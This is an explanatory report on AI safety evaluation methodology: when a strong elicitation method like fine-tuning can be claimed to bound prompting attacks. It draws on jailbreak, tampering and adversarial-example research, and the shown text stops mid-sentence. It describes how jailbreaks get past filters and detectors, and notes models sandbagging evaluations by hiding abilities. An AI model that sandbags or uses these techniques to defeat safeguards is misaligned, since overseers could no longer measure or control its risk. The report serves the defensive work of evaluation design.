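# Using one elicitation method as an upper bound on others in AI safety evaluations

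## What an upper-bound claim is and why evaluators want one

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something dangerous, or will help a person who wants to. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, evaluators mostly try to draw out the dangerous behaviour and score the result. Any procedure for drawing it out, such as a carefully worded prompt, extra tools or more training, is called an elicitation method. Nobody can try every method, so an evaluator may make an upper-bound claim, which means running one strong method and arguing that it scores at least as high as every weaker method would, including methods that nobody has invented yet.

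Suppose a developer's model must not give useful help with a dangerous pathogen. Testers have tried five kinds of prompt, and the most effective got useful answers to 12 of 100 test questions, below the 50 that the developer's policy treats as dangerous. The model is about to go on sale, and the developer has to say what a sixth kind of prompt might do, but the five results alone are little help in predicting that.

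### A search finds only a lower bound

The highest risk score that testers have found is a lower bound on the worst case. *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* (Gal, 2024) illustrates this with an imaginary cooking assistant that is asked how to get chips out of a deep fryer and a cake out of the oven. Under an ordinary prompt, both answers are safe and the risk score is 0. If the prompt says that the kitchen has no utensils, the assistant might recommend using fingers for the chips, which raises the score to 0.5. If the prompt also rules out oven gloves, the score reaches 1. The score rises because the tester tried harder, not because the assistant changed. Each successful attempt moves the estimate up towards the true risk, which failed attempts do not reduce.

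Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, list the lack of an upper bound among the limits that evaluators cannot overcome within the current paradigm. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, explain that a developer's published result reflects the prompts, tools and training budget the developer used, and that an outsider with better tools or more computing power can beat it. ChatGPT is an early example. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, recall that it went through months of evaluation, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its public release.

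Evaluators can't test a model on every possible input. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a typical model has a vocabulary of around 100,000 tokens. There are therefore about 10^100 different strings of 20 tokens, which is roughly the length of a sentence. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper et al., 2025) notes that this is vastly more than the number of particles in the known universe. Real prompts can be many pages long.

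Testing a sample of prompts can give an upper bound on the harm rate, but only for prompts drawn the same way as the sample. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that zero harmful outputs in 520 independent prompts put the harm rate below 0.57 percent, or about one in 174, with 95 percent confidence. Kaur also shows that this bound doesn't extend to other prompts without some assumption linking them to the test prompts, because harmful inputs could be almost absent from the test and make up nearly all the inputs in use. An attacker creates that situation on purpose. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, point out that a failure that chance would trigger once in a million times may work every time for someone who controls the trigger.

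*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) considers evaluators who see only a model's inputs and outputs. If the condition that triggers the bad behaviour appears in a fraction ε of test inputs, they need on the order of 1/ε queries to detect it. For the hardest models in the proof, choosing each query based on earlier answers does not help.

All of this assumes that the model isn't working against the test. But a model might be sandbagging, which means performing below its ability in an evaluation. Mahran (2026) proves in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that an evaluator who looks only at behaviour cannot distinguish a weaker model from a stronger one that imitates it exactly. According to Mahran, more elicitation doesn't help either if it leaves the concealment in place. So a method that works on the model's internals helps here only if it removes the concealment.

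A release decision needs an upper bound, a level that the worst case will not exceed. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, observes that evaluations often aim for such a bound, so they need to elicit maximal rather than average performance. The distinction matters because changing only how a multiple-choice question labels its options can shift accuracy by about five percentage points. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) also argues that abilities that need unusually good conditions today may soon become widespread, and that seeing them early gives institutions and policymakers time to prepare.

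Since the developer cannot test the unknown attacker, it usually tests a substitute. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes replacing the untrusted person or model with a "bounding adversary" that is at least as dangerous. For example, a hundred full-time contractors might stand in for lone terrorists, on the argument that they have more labour and probably more skill. The upper-bound claim in this report's title applies the same substitution to elicitation methods, using a strong one to stand in for all the weak ones.

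### The methods involved

Prompting changes only the model's input. When testers or attackers use it to elicit harmful behaviour, it is an input-space attack. This is the only kind of attack available to most users of a model that runs on its developer's servers.

Fine-tuning continues the model's training on a chosen set of examples. This changes its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added alongside them. Activation editing also leaves the weights unchanged, but changes the activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes while processing an input. Methods that alter weights or activations are called tampering attacks.

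Developers have two common ways to suppress dangerous behaviour. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Unlearning is meant to remove hazardous knowledge while leaving the model's other abilities intact. Either may leave hazardous knowledge in the model that its ordinary answers don't reveal, which is why tampering is an attractive test. Our developer can fine-tune a private copy of the model to stop refusing and test which questions it can answer, without having to guess a prompt that would get past the refusals. Suppose the copy gives useful answers to 31 of the 100 questions.

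### Writing the claim down

Let S(a, M, T) be the score that elicitation method *a* gets from model *M* on task set *T*, under one fixed scoring rule. The *a* is necessary because, as Kaur notes, a harm rate depends on the elicitation procedure and the scoring rule as well as the model. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, raises the same problem with claims that a model can or cannot do something. Without the elicitation method, such a claim describes only a test configuration.

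Now call the strong method *b*, the bounding method, and let *A* be the set of bounded methods, the ones it is supposed to cover. The dominance claim is

S(b, M, T) ≥ S(a, M, T) for every method *a* in *A*, every model *M* in a stated class and every task set *T* in a stated range.

Write W(M, T) for the highest score that any method in *A* could reach, whether or not anyone has thought of it. If the five prompts belong to *A*, then, leaving aside noise in the scoring,

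best score of the five prompts ≤ W(M, T) ≤ S(b, M, T).

The left-hand inequality is true by definition. The right-hand one is the dominance claim, which needs an argument. If the claim holds, then with the developer's numbers W lies between 12 and 31, and no kind of prompt can reach 50, including kinds the developer hasn't tried.

The inequality gives only an upper limit on W. If the fine-tuned copy had scored 71, the developer would have learned that W lies somewhere between 12 and 71, not that some prompt reaches 71, and this may be of no use for a release decision. The inequality also has to hold in every case, so a single model or test item on which some prompt beats fine-tuning makes the claim false as written. This is one reason to want a safety margin between the measured bound and the dangerous level (here 19 points) when the number goes into a safety case, the structured argument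 that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### Proof, track record and correlation

When evaluators write that fine-tuning "bounds" prompting, they sometimes mean that this has been proven, sometimes that it has held in past tests, and sometimes only that the two methods' results are correlated, and these claims support very different conclusions.

A proof would cover every method in *A* without anyone having to run them. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for this level of assurance, a formal proof that a system obeys a safety specification on all inputs, relative to a mathematical model of the world. The nearest equivalent for the dominance claim is an argument that some change to the weights can do whatever a prompt can do to a model. Even if that is right, it concerns the best possible change to the weights, while the developer has only the change that one training run found. Redwood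 Research defines elicitation as a procedure that upper-bounds performance, but this is a goal that a given run may miss, and Redwood still calls elicitation's effectiveness "a messy empirical question".

Experiments can supply a track record. Suppose fine-tuning has matched or beaten the best known prompt on 59 of 60 models. This is good evidence that fine-tuning usually does at least as well, but the sixtieth model is a counterexample to the inequality, and the developer would want to know what was odd about it. A perfect 60 out of 60 would be better but would still leave room for exceptions on nearly 5 percent of models, by the same arithmetic that Kaur applies to a clean test sheet. Even that figure holds only if the 60 models are independent and the next model resembles them, which is a generous assumption.

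Correlation is weaker again for this purpose, though it is easy to mistake for a bound. Two methods correlate when models that score high under one tend to score high under the other. Here are invented scores for four models:

| Model | Fine-tuning score | Prompt score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 25 |
| 2 | 20 | 45 |
| 3 | 30 | 65 |
| 4 | 40 | 85 |

Each prompt score is twice the fine-tuning score plus five, so the correlation is 1, yet prompting gives the higher score on all four models. A developer who fine-tuned model 3, measured a score of 30 and compared it with a limit of 50 would release a model that scores 65 when prompted. An upper bound can also hold without any correlation. Fine-tuning scores of 90, 88, 88 and 90 would bound prompt scores of 10, 20, 30 and 40, but the correlation between them is zero.

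Correlation is useful for forecasting. Someone who knows the line in the table can use a fine-tuning score of 30 to forecast a prompt score of 65. But fitting that line requires prompt scores, which don't exist for prompts nobody has written. In their tampering experiments, Che and colleagues sensibly report separately which attacks tended to outscore prompts and which had scores that correlated with prompt scores.

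### Testing above the expected load

The reasoning behind a bounding method comes from engineering. Che and colleagues draw on *Generalizing the safety factor approach* (Clausen, Hansson and Nilsson, 2006) for the principle that engineers should test a safety-critical system under stresses at least as extreme as those they expect in use. Engineers design a building, for example, to carry several times the weight they expect it to hold. Similarly, evaluators should attack a model's weights before its release, even if users will only be able to prompt it.

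A safety factor is usually the ratio between the largest load that does not cause a given kind of failure and the load actually applied. Hansson's encyclopedia article *Safety Factors* says the extra strength guards against higher loads or worse material than foreseen, imperfect theory of the failure, unknown ways of failing, and human error. Most of this applies to AI evaluations too. A prompt that the testers did not try is like an unforeseen load, and nobody has a complete theory of why some prompts elicit a behavior and others do not. *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* (Clausen and Cantwell, 2007) classes such rules as decision methods rather than criteria of rightness. It seems right to treat a fine-tuning score the same way, since it can be a sensible basis for acting on incomplete data without being a proof.

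The comparison with load-testing a bridge has two weaknesses. Weight on a bridge is measured in tonnes, and a span that holds 40 will ordinarily hold 20. Fine-tuning and prompting have no common unit, so calling one of them stronger already assumes much of what the evaluator is trying to show. Even in engineering, one overload test does not cover every kind of failure. Hansson notes that a structure may need one safety factor against bending out of shape and another against fatigue, the slow weakening that comes from repeated stress. Similarly, a prompt might produce the dangerous behaviour through a mechanism that the fine-tuning run did not test.

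Aircraft are a doubtful model for another reason. A comment on the online essay *We need a science of evals* noted that an aviation test has to show that a plane can fly at least a certain distance, whereas a safety evaluation has to show that a model's capabilities do not exceed a certain level. Another comment on the essay added that aircraft are safe because engineers know the conditions they will fly in, and that those conditions vary along far fewer dimensions than the situations an AI system meets. Engineering theory matters as well. Explicit safety factors date from the 1860s, according to Hansson, yet about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Dalrymple and colleagues credit a deeper understanding of civil engineering for the later fall in the collapse rate to under 0.4 percent per decade.

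The largest difference is that an attacker, unlike a load on a bridge, adapts. Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* contrasts Murphy's computer, where things go wrong by accident, with Satan's, where a hostile opponent causes wrong answers at the worst possible moment. An attacker who learns that a developer relied on fine-tuning can look for the prompts on which fine-tuning falls short. A record of 59 wins in 60 may therefore overstate how reliably the bound will hold after release if testers gathered it with prompts that nobody wrote to beat the bound.

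## Stating exactly which method is supposed to bound which

The claim that fine-tuning bounds prompting is too vague to test. If a prompt beats the fine-tuned copy, the developer can reply that better fine-tuning would have won. A critic can also fine-tune a model badly, beat it with an ordinary prompt and call the claim false. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, describe the same problem in research on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a machine learning system err. They argue that a claim about a defence needs a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, because without one the claim is often either impossible to falsify or trivially false.

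A dominance claim involves two attackers, so it needs to describe both the testers who run the bounding method and whoever might use the bounded methods. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* similarly advises developers to begin by stating what the safeguards must prevent, which threat actors they are meant to stop and what the developer is assuming.

### Bounding people and bounding the model

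Redwood Research distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most that a person could get out of a model by prompting it, giving it tools or fine-tuning it. Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates the most that the model itself might do because something it reads after release unlocks dangerous behaviour. This could happen without an attacker, for example if a model sandbags in the evaluation and stops once deployed. Both purposes call for a bounding adversary. In human-bounding elicitation, a test team stands in for the people using the model. In generalization-bounding elicitation, the adversary is a copy of the model altered to behave as badly as the original plausibly might.

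Whether a test team is a fair replacement for human attackers depends on labour and skill, at least while the deployment stays the same. The developer can count its hundred contractors and compare their training with that of likely terrorists. Terrorists can also use methods from the whole open-source community, which is arguably more capable than any hundred contractors, but Redwood argues that the contractors can read the same published research. This seems right for published methods, though it doesn't help with methods that attackers share privately.

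Counting staff is much less useful when the worry is the model's own behaviour. If a model hides an ability, a thousand contractors may get the same weak answers as a hundred unless their methods remove the cause, which might be sandbagging, a leftover aversion to harmful tasks or a habit of imitating humans. Human skill can even mislead, because a model trained to copy human experts might do worse than one using its own strategy. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents called the scoring function about eight times as often as the human participants did. Redwood's reasons for expecting fine-tuning to remove sandbagging concern how training works, so comparing labour and skill can't settle whether they hold.

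According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires elicitation to match the capabilities of potential misusers and to minimise deception by the model. Evaluators making a dominance claim should therefore specify whether the bounded methods are the prompts that people might write or all the inputs that the model might receive.

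### What the score measures

Compliance is whether a model answers a harmful request, and capability is how good the answer is. Fine-tuning can bound one without bounding the other. Suppose the developer's fine-tuned copy answers 95 of the 100 pathogen questions but only 31 of them usefully, because the extra training damaged some of its knowledge. A sixth prompt gets the original model to answer only 40 questions, but 35 of those answers are useful. The fine-tuned result is then an upper bound on the prompt's compliance but not on its capability. Che and colleagues measure the two separately, scoring unlearned models by their accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and refusal-trained models by their compliance with harmful requests.

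The choice of judge can also change the result of a comparison. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give an example in which attacks succeed exactly half the time on each of two systems. An automated judge is right 80 percent of the time on both, yet on average it reports a success rate of 60 percent for one and 46 percent for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each. They also cite an experiment in which changing the judge reversed the result. With a rule-based judge, an attack's success rate was 24 percent on Claude Haiku and 40 percent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64 and 36 percent.

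The paper covers only attacks through prompts and settings, but the problem could well be worse for a dominance claim, since a fine-tuned copy may write quite differently from the original model. An evaluator should name the judge in the claim and check its error rate separately for each method, because the judge's errors alone could easily produce a lead of 35 to 31.

Writing out the inequality also helps, because its direction is easy to confuse. Che and colleagues' results suggest that fine-tuning tends to overestimate how well prompts will work, and so to underestimate robustness. But in their list of contributions, they write that fine-tuning can "conservatively over-estimate a model's robustness".

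### Which models and which questions

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) notes that one model may exist in versions with different fine-tuning, tools or safety mitigations. A result for one version may not hold for another. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing resistance to tampering, found signs that this resistance differs between a base model and the version its developer trained further for release. The difference went in opposite directions for the Llama-3 and Qwen3 model families.

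A claim that tampering attacks give an upper bound on input-space attacks may hold for unlearned models but fail for ordinary ones. All the models that Che and colleagues tested derive from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They took the best version from each of eight unlearning methods, and on all eight the strongest tampering attack beat the strongest input-space attack, by 7 to 40 percentage points. On the original model, which had unlearned nothing, the strongest input-space attack reached 75 percent accuracy and the strongest tampering attack reached 71. A four-point difference on one model is weak evidence, but the result makes sense because fine-tuning has little to recover when nothing has been suppressed.

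The test questions must be chosen with the same care. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten prompts that an earlier study had used to test for forbidden political activity. Complying with only one of them would clearly break OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. If a model answers a question without any attack, that question can't show which attack is stronger, and a test full of such questions makes any two methods look alike.

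### Access, effort and number of tries

The claim should specify what each attacker can access or change. The testers can change the weights, while a user might be able to send only text, or might also be able to send images or fine-tune the model through the developer's service. The claim should also specify how much effort each attacker can put in. The EU code does this for one kind of attack on a developer's security, describing the attackers as about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. A claim about prompts could describe its attackers in the same way.

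A developer can also make a weak claim true by limiting the budget. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, object to artificial limits on an attacker's computing power, arguing that a defence is no more robust because an attack takes ten seconds rather than one. The developer should therefore base the budget on evidence about who might attack, and set it before seeing the results.

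The number of tries is easy to overlook and can decide the outcome. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examine a published comparison in which one attack succeeded on 89 percent of requests and another on 31 percent. The first figure counted the best of 392 responses to each request, and the second counted a single response. If each response has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 is

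1 − 0.99^392 ≈ 0.98.

One experiment tested repetition alone by sending plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with the randomness of its answers turned up. At least one response succeeded for 83 percent of the requests. The best of 17 more elaborate attacks in an earlier study reached 88 percent on the same model, although the two studies used different judges.

A fine-tuned copy that gets one try per question is a poor upper bound on what a user who can keep asking could elicit. Suppose a prompt has a 1 percent chance per try of getting a useful answer to each of the 69 questions that the developer's copy failed. A user who tried it 392 times on each question would expect useful answers to about 68 of them. Giving the copy the same number of tries makes the comparison fairer.

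### One prompt for every question, or one for each

An attacker may use the same prompt wording for every request or choose a different one each time. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, shows how large the difference in success rate can be. Take *n* questions and *n* attacks, where each attack works on exactly one question and no two work on the same one. Any single attack has a success rate of 1/*n*, but an attacker who picks the right attack for each question succeeds on all of them. With 100 questions, an evaluator who reports the success rate of the best single attack would report 1 percent when the true worst case is 100 percent.

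Goodfellow's remedy is attack bundling, which means taking the best result on each question before averaging. Let *s(a, x)* be 1 if attack *a* works on question *x* and 0 if it doesn't. Then

max over *a* of [mean over *x* of *s(a, x)*] ≤ mean over *x* of [max over *a* of *s(a, x)*].

The left side is the best single attack and the right side is the bundle. In Goodfellow's example, the left side shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, while the right side stays at 1.

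This could overturn the developer's result. The best of its five prompts got useful answers to 12 questions. If all five got 12, with no overlap, a user who chose the right prompt for each question would get 60. That is more than both the fine-tuned copy's 31 and the 50 that the policy treats as dangerous. The developer can check this from its existing records. Even the bundled score is only a lower bound on the worst case.

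Bundling assumes that the attacker can try several attacks and see which one worked. Goodfellow notes that this may fail if the service bans people who experiment, if the model's answers vary at random, or if the attacker has time for only one attempt. It may also fail for dangerous knowledge, because a novice with five different answers may not know which is correct, even though any user can see at once whether a model has refused. Bundling may therefore overstate what a novice can do, which is the safer error when setting an upper bound on prompting.

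Che and colleagues used only universal attacks, which have to work across all prompts. They reasoned that an attack fitted to one multiple-choice question might force the model to output the right letter without drawing on any knowledge. That is a sensible way to measure knowledge, but their comparison therefore doesn't cover attackers who tailor a prompt to each question.

### Winning on average

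Even with one prompt and equal tries, a method can win overall and lose where it matters. Here are invented scores out of 10 for the quality of three answers:

| Question | Fine-tuned copy | Prompted original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Average | 6 | 4 |

Fine-tuning bounds prompting on average, by 6 to 4, but prompting beats it on question 3. A case like this, where a bounded method beats the bounding method, is an exception. If the answers to questions 1 and 2 are in any textbook and question 3 is the step that usually defeats amateurs, the average hides the only result the developer needed. Che and colleagues compare each model's accuracy over a whole set of questions, so their comparison would not show such exceptions.

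A per-item claim requires fine-tuning to do at least as well as prompting on every question. If this holds for every prompt, fine-tuning also does at least as well on average as the bundle and the best single prompt, but a higher average doesn't show that fine-tuning does better on any particular question. A per-item claim is also much more likely to look false by chance. A fine-tuned copy that succeeds 90 percent of the time on every question will fail about ten of 100 questions on a single pass, and a mediocre prompt may happen to succeed on some of those. Evaluators making a per-item claim should compare success rates over repeated tries and state how large a difference counts as an exception.

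### A claim that could turn out false

Athalye and colleagues give an example of a complete claim from image recognition, which is that a classifier keeps 90 percent accuracy when an attacker with full access to it may change each pixel by at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Anyone who pushes the accuracy below 90 percent within those limits has refuted the claim.

Compare "Fine-tuning gives an upper bound on the risk from jailbreaks". The developer could replace that sentence with this:

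> The claim covers version 1.0 of the model, with its refusal training in place, and our 100 pathogen questions. Two biologists who do not know which method produced an answer decide whether it is useful. We fine-tune one copy by a procedure written down in advance and give it 20 tries at each question. No team of up to ten people working for three months will get useful answers to more questions than the copy did. The team can send only text and has 20 tries at each question, but it can change the prompt between questions.

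Suppose the copy gives useful answers to 38 questions. A team that gets 39 within these terms refutes the claim. If a team gets 60 by sending images, the developer would have good reason to delay the release, but the result would not refute the claim, because Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack must stay within the stated threat model to count as a refutation. For a per-item bound, the last sentence would instead say that no such team will get a useful answer to any question that the copy failed, and one such answer would refute it.

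## Arguing that the stronger method can do everything the weaker one can

The containment argument is that if a stronger attacker has every option a weaker one has, its best possible score is at least as high. For example, suppose one attacker can only send text to a model, while another can send the same text and also change the model's weights. The second attacker can match any result the first one gets by sending the same text and leaving the weights alone.

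The difficulty is that testers only know the score they reached, not the best possible one. As before, let W be the best score that any bounded method could reach, and let V be the best score that the stronger attacker could reach. Containment gives W ≤ V. Let S be the score that the testers got when they used the stronger method. S can't exceed V either, so W and S both lie at or below V, and containment alone does not put them in order. S is an upper bound on W only if

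V − S ≤ V − W.

The left side is how much the testers' search missed, and the right side is the advantage from the extra options. Suppose the best possible change to the weights would get useful answers to 80 of the developer's pathogen questions, and the best possible prompt would get 45. The developer's fine-tuned copy got 31, so the search missed 49 points. That is more than the 35-point advantage, so the bound fails even though containment holds. If the copy had scored 60, the search would have missed only 20 points and the bound would hold. The smaller the advantage, the less the search can miss before the bound fails.

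The argument therefore has three premises, and each can fail separately. The weaker attacker's options must be a subset of the stronger one's. Both attackers must be trying to maximize the same score on the same system. The stronger attacker's search must also come close enough to its best option.

### Which options contain which

The argument is clearest when comparing full access to a model with query access. Someone who has the weights can run a private copy of the model and send it anything an ordinary user could. Carlini and colleagues call attacks with full access a "strict super-set" of attacks without it, and conclude that a test with full access also covers attackers who lack it, but not the other way round.

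A larger budget also includes everything a smaller one allows. In research on image classifiers, the budget limits how far an attacker may alter a picture, and any picture within a limit of 0.03 per pixel is also within a limit of 0.06. Similarly, a fine-tuning budget of up to 1,000 training steps includes a budget of up to 100. A run of exactly 1,000 steps does not, because the model might have given its best answers at step 100 and lost knowledge afterwards. Testers can catch this by saving and scoring versions of the model during training.

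Some attacks directly alter the numbers that a language model computes from text, rather than the text itself. The model first converts each token into an embedding, a fixed list of numbers. In *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026) write this conversion as a function from tokens to vectors, so a prompt of *n* tokens becomes *n* vectors. An attacker who can choose all *n* vectors freely can choose the ones that belong to real tokens, so the attacker's options include every prompt of up to *n* tokens.

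A limit on how far the vectors may move usually breaks this containment. Suppose each token has only two numbers, with "cake" at (1.0, 0.2) and "bread" at (0.7, 0.6), a distance of 0.5. An attacker who may move each vector by at most 0.1 has infinitely many options near "cake" but can't reach "bread", which a user can simply type. Free vectors added after a fixed question have a similar gap, since they cover any text added at the end but not a rewording of the question. Dubey and colleagues found that random changes to a prompt's own vectors outdid an optimised set of extra vectors at the end. Containment doesn't rule that out, because the first attack added no vectors and the second left the prompt's own vectors unchanged.

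Budgets may also be measured in different ways, and then often neither contains the other. Researchers may measure a change to an image by its ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any one pixel, or by its ℓ1 norm, the sum of all the changes. In MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, each image has 784 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 lets an attacker shift every pixel by 0.3, for a total change of about 235. An ℓ1 budget of 10 forbids that, but it allows turning ten black pixels white, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) used these two budgets in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. A model they trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks classified 91 percent of images correctly under those attacks but only 12 percent under ℓ1 attacks.

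They also prove that no classifier can resist both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks in one simple setting. Each example has a label, plus or minus with equal probability, one strong feature that usually matches the label, and many weak features that are each slightly correlated with it. A small ℓ1 change can reverse the strong feature, and a small ℓ∞ change can reverse all the weak ones. But a plus example with its weak features reversed is statistically identical to a minus example with its strong feature reversed. Any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other, so the classifier's accuracies under the two attacks add up to at most 1. Guessing gets one half under each, so no classifier can beat guessing under both. In this setting, an evaluator who tested with only one kind of attack would prefer models that are weak against the other.

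Testing each kind of attack separately may not be enough either. Tramèr and Boneh trained another MNIST model against both ℓ∞ noise and small rotations and shifts. Its accuracy was 84 percent when the attacker used whichever of the two was more effective on each image, but 63 percent when the attacker combined weaker versions of both. By analogy, a developer who has bounded what text attacks and image attacks can each elicit hasn't bounded what a user can elicit by combining them.

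Fine-tuning also can't do everything that prompting can, and this is the comparison our developer cares about. Even if some setting of the weights could reproduce the effect of any given prompt, a few hundred training steps on chosen examples reach only a tiny part of the possible settings, and the right one may not be among them. A prompt can also supply information that the training examples lacked, such as pages from a specialist paper.

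The developer could restore containment by letting the testers both fine-tune and prompt the model, since prompting after zero steps of fine-tuning is the same as prompting alone. But the testers would then have to search through prompts again, which the developer chose fine-tuning to avoid.

### The same score on the same system

An attack can be very good at something other than what the evaluator measures. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, note that most current jailbreaking attacks try to make the model begin its reply with "sure". This is a convenient target for a search, but a reply can begin with "sure" and contain nothing useful. Fine-tuning has a similar mismatch, because it trains a copy of the model to imitate example answers, while the developer's score counts answers that would help someone work with a pathogen.

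An attack's success rate depends on the system it was developed against. Chen and colleagues attacked Llama-3-8B-Instruct behind a filter that rejects unusual-looking text. When they searched for attacks against the model and filter together, they succeeded on 88 percent of 50 harmful requests. When they searched against the model alone and then tried the resulting attacks on the filtered model, they succeeded on 8 percent. An evaluator who saw only the second result might conclude that the filter was strong, when success was low because the search had left the filter out.

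Our developer's fine-tuned copy runs without the filters that will surround the product. If those filters can only block answers, leaving them out cannot lower the score of any given attack, so any error from this mismatch would overestimate the risk. Leaving out other additions could lower the score. A search tool, for example, could supply facts that the bare model lacks.

Adding a defence can make a model easier to jailbreak. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested six defences on six open-weight models with jailbreak prompts, most of them from public sources. One defence, SmoothLLM, alters random characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote over the model's responses. Phi-4 complied with 38 of 100 attacks with SmoothLLM and 24 without it. This was the largest rise among 30 comparisons, so part of it may be chance, but it is a good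 reason to test with the product's actual defences in place.

### Whether the search finds the best option

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known attempt to defend the last premise. The paper studies projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack on image classifiers. The attacker computes the gradient, which shows how a slight change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error, and takes a small step that raises the error. The attacker repeats this process, moving the image back within the allowed budget whenever a step exceeds it.

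Such a search could easily get stuck on a low peak. To test this, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different peaks, but all were almost equally high, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients will find a much higher peak than PGD does, and called PGD a "universal" adversary among these first-order attacks. If so, an evaluator could run PGD in place of all other first-order attacks. *Towards Deep Learning Models* says that isolated, much higher peaks might exist, though the 100,000 restarts suggest that gradients would rarely lead to them. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) still summarises the result as showing that PGD reliably approximates the worst case for first-order attackers.

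The conjecture has held up fairly well for the kind of attack that Mądry and colleagues trained against. Athalye and colleagues attacked the Mądry defence on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and it kept 47 percent accuracy, in line with the original claim.

The result was different under the ℓ2 norm, the ordinary straight-line distance between two images. Mądry and colleagues had tested their MNIST model with PGD under this norm and reported significant resistance. Tramèr and Boneh trained a model in the same way and found that it kept 78 percent accuracy under ℓ2 PGD attacks. An attack that used only the model's chosen label, and no gradients, cut this to 14 percent.

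Tramèr and Boneh traced the failure to the model's first layer, which had learned to ignore brightness below a threshold of about 0.3. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black, so a slight change to one of them has no effect and its gradient is zero. The gradient therefore doesn't indicate which pixels PGD should push past the threshold, while an attack that tries larger changes and checks the label can find them. This means an evaluator can't use PGD to stand in for every attacker with less access, though it doesn't refute the conjecture, which is about attackers who rely on gradients.

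Athalye and colleagues found that such failures were common among nine defences from a 2018 machine learning conference that were claimed to withstand attackers with full access. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that they made the gradients useless for attack without removing the inputs that fool the model. Some included steps such as rounding, which leave the gradient missing or wrong. Others added randomness, so that a gradient computed on one draw misled the attacker on the next. In others, long chains of computation made the gradient too small or too large to use. After working around these obstacles, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

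One of the broken defences, thermometer encoding, converts each pixel's brightness into a row of ones and zeros. Its designers combined it with training on attacked images and reported 80 percent accuracy against their full-access attack. But images built to fool a different model, without access to the defended one, lowered accuracy to 67 percent. An attacker with full access could have used those same images, so the full-access attack must have missed some images that fool the model. Athalye and colleagues then computed gradients using a smooth approximation of the encoding, and accuracy fell to 30 percent.

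The containment argument is useful for checking the testers' work. If the stronger attacker has every option the weaker one has, any case where only the weaker attacker succeeds proves that the stronger attacker's search fell short. Carlini and colleagues recommend running gradient-free attacks for this reason, and looking closely at any input on which they succeed and the full-access attack fails. Finding no such input is weaker evidence that the search was thorough, since both attacks may have missed the same thing.

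Language models show similar problems. In the experiment on the filtered Llama model, Chen and colleagues found that using gradients to choose tokens lowered success from 88 to 43 percent, although the three runs varied widely, from 4 to 82 percent. Relying on gradients can evidently make the search worse, even though having them cannot make an attacker's best option worse. Chen and colleagues also attacked safety detectors that randomly alter their input, and the detectors appeared more than 60 percent robust. The attackers could add 20 tokens, which should be plenty to make a harmful request look harmless to a detector, so they infer that the randomness obstructed the search. Fine-tuning also follows gradients, so a model might resist it for a similar reason and still answer a well-chosen prompt.

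Nobody has a general way to measure how much a search has missed. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that many researchers use to rank image classifiers. A classifier may score well because its defence is strong or because the attacks are weak, and the test doesn't show which. The paper proposes comparing any set of attacks, input by input, with the best result from a much larger pool. This is an improvement, and the sets of attacks the paper selected matched or beat AutoAttack on most of the 13 defences tested. But the pool contains only attacks that somebody has already invented.

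### What a certificate proves

Certified robustness replaces the search with a proof that no change of a stated kind and size can alter a system's decision. The usual technique is randomised smoothing, which averages the system's decisions over many randomly altered copies of the input.

Consider a detector that flags harmful prompts. The developer makes many copies of each prompt, hides every token in each copy with probability β, and rejects the prompt if the detector flags more than half of the copies. Suppose the detector flags a share *p* of the copies of some harmful prompt. An attacker now replaces *d* of its tokens. With probability β^*d*, a copy hides all *d* replacements, and it is then identical to a copy of the original. Chen and colleagues show that the detector must therefore flag at least

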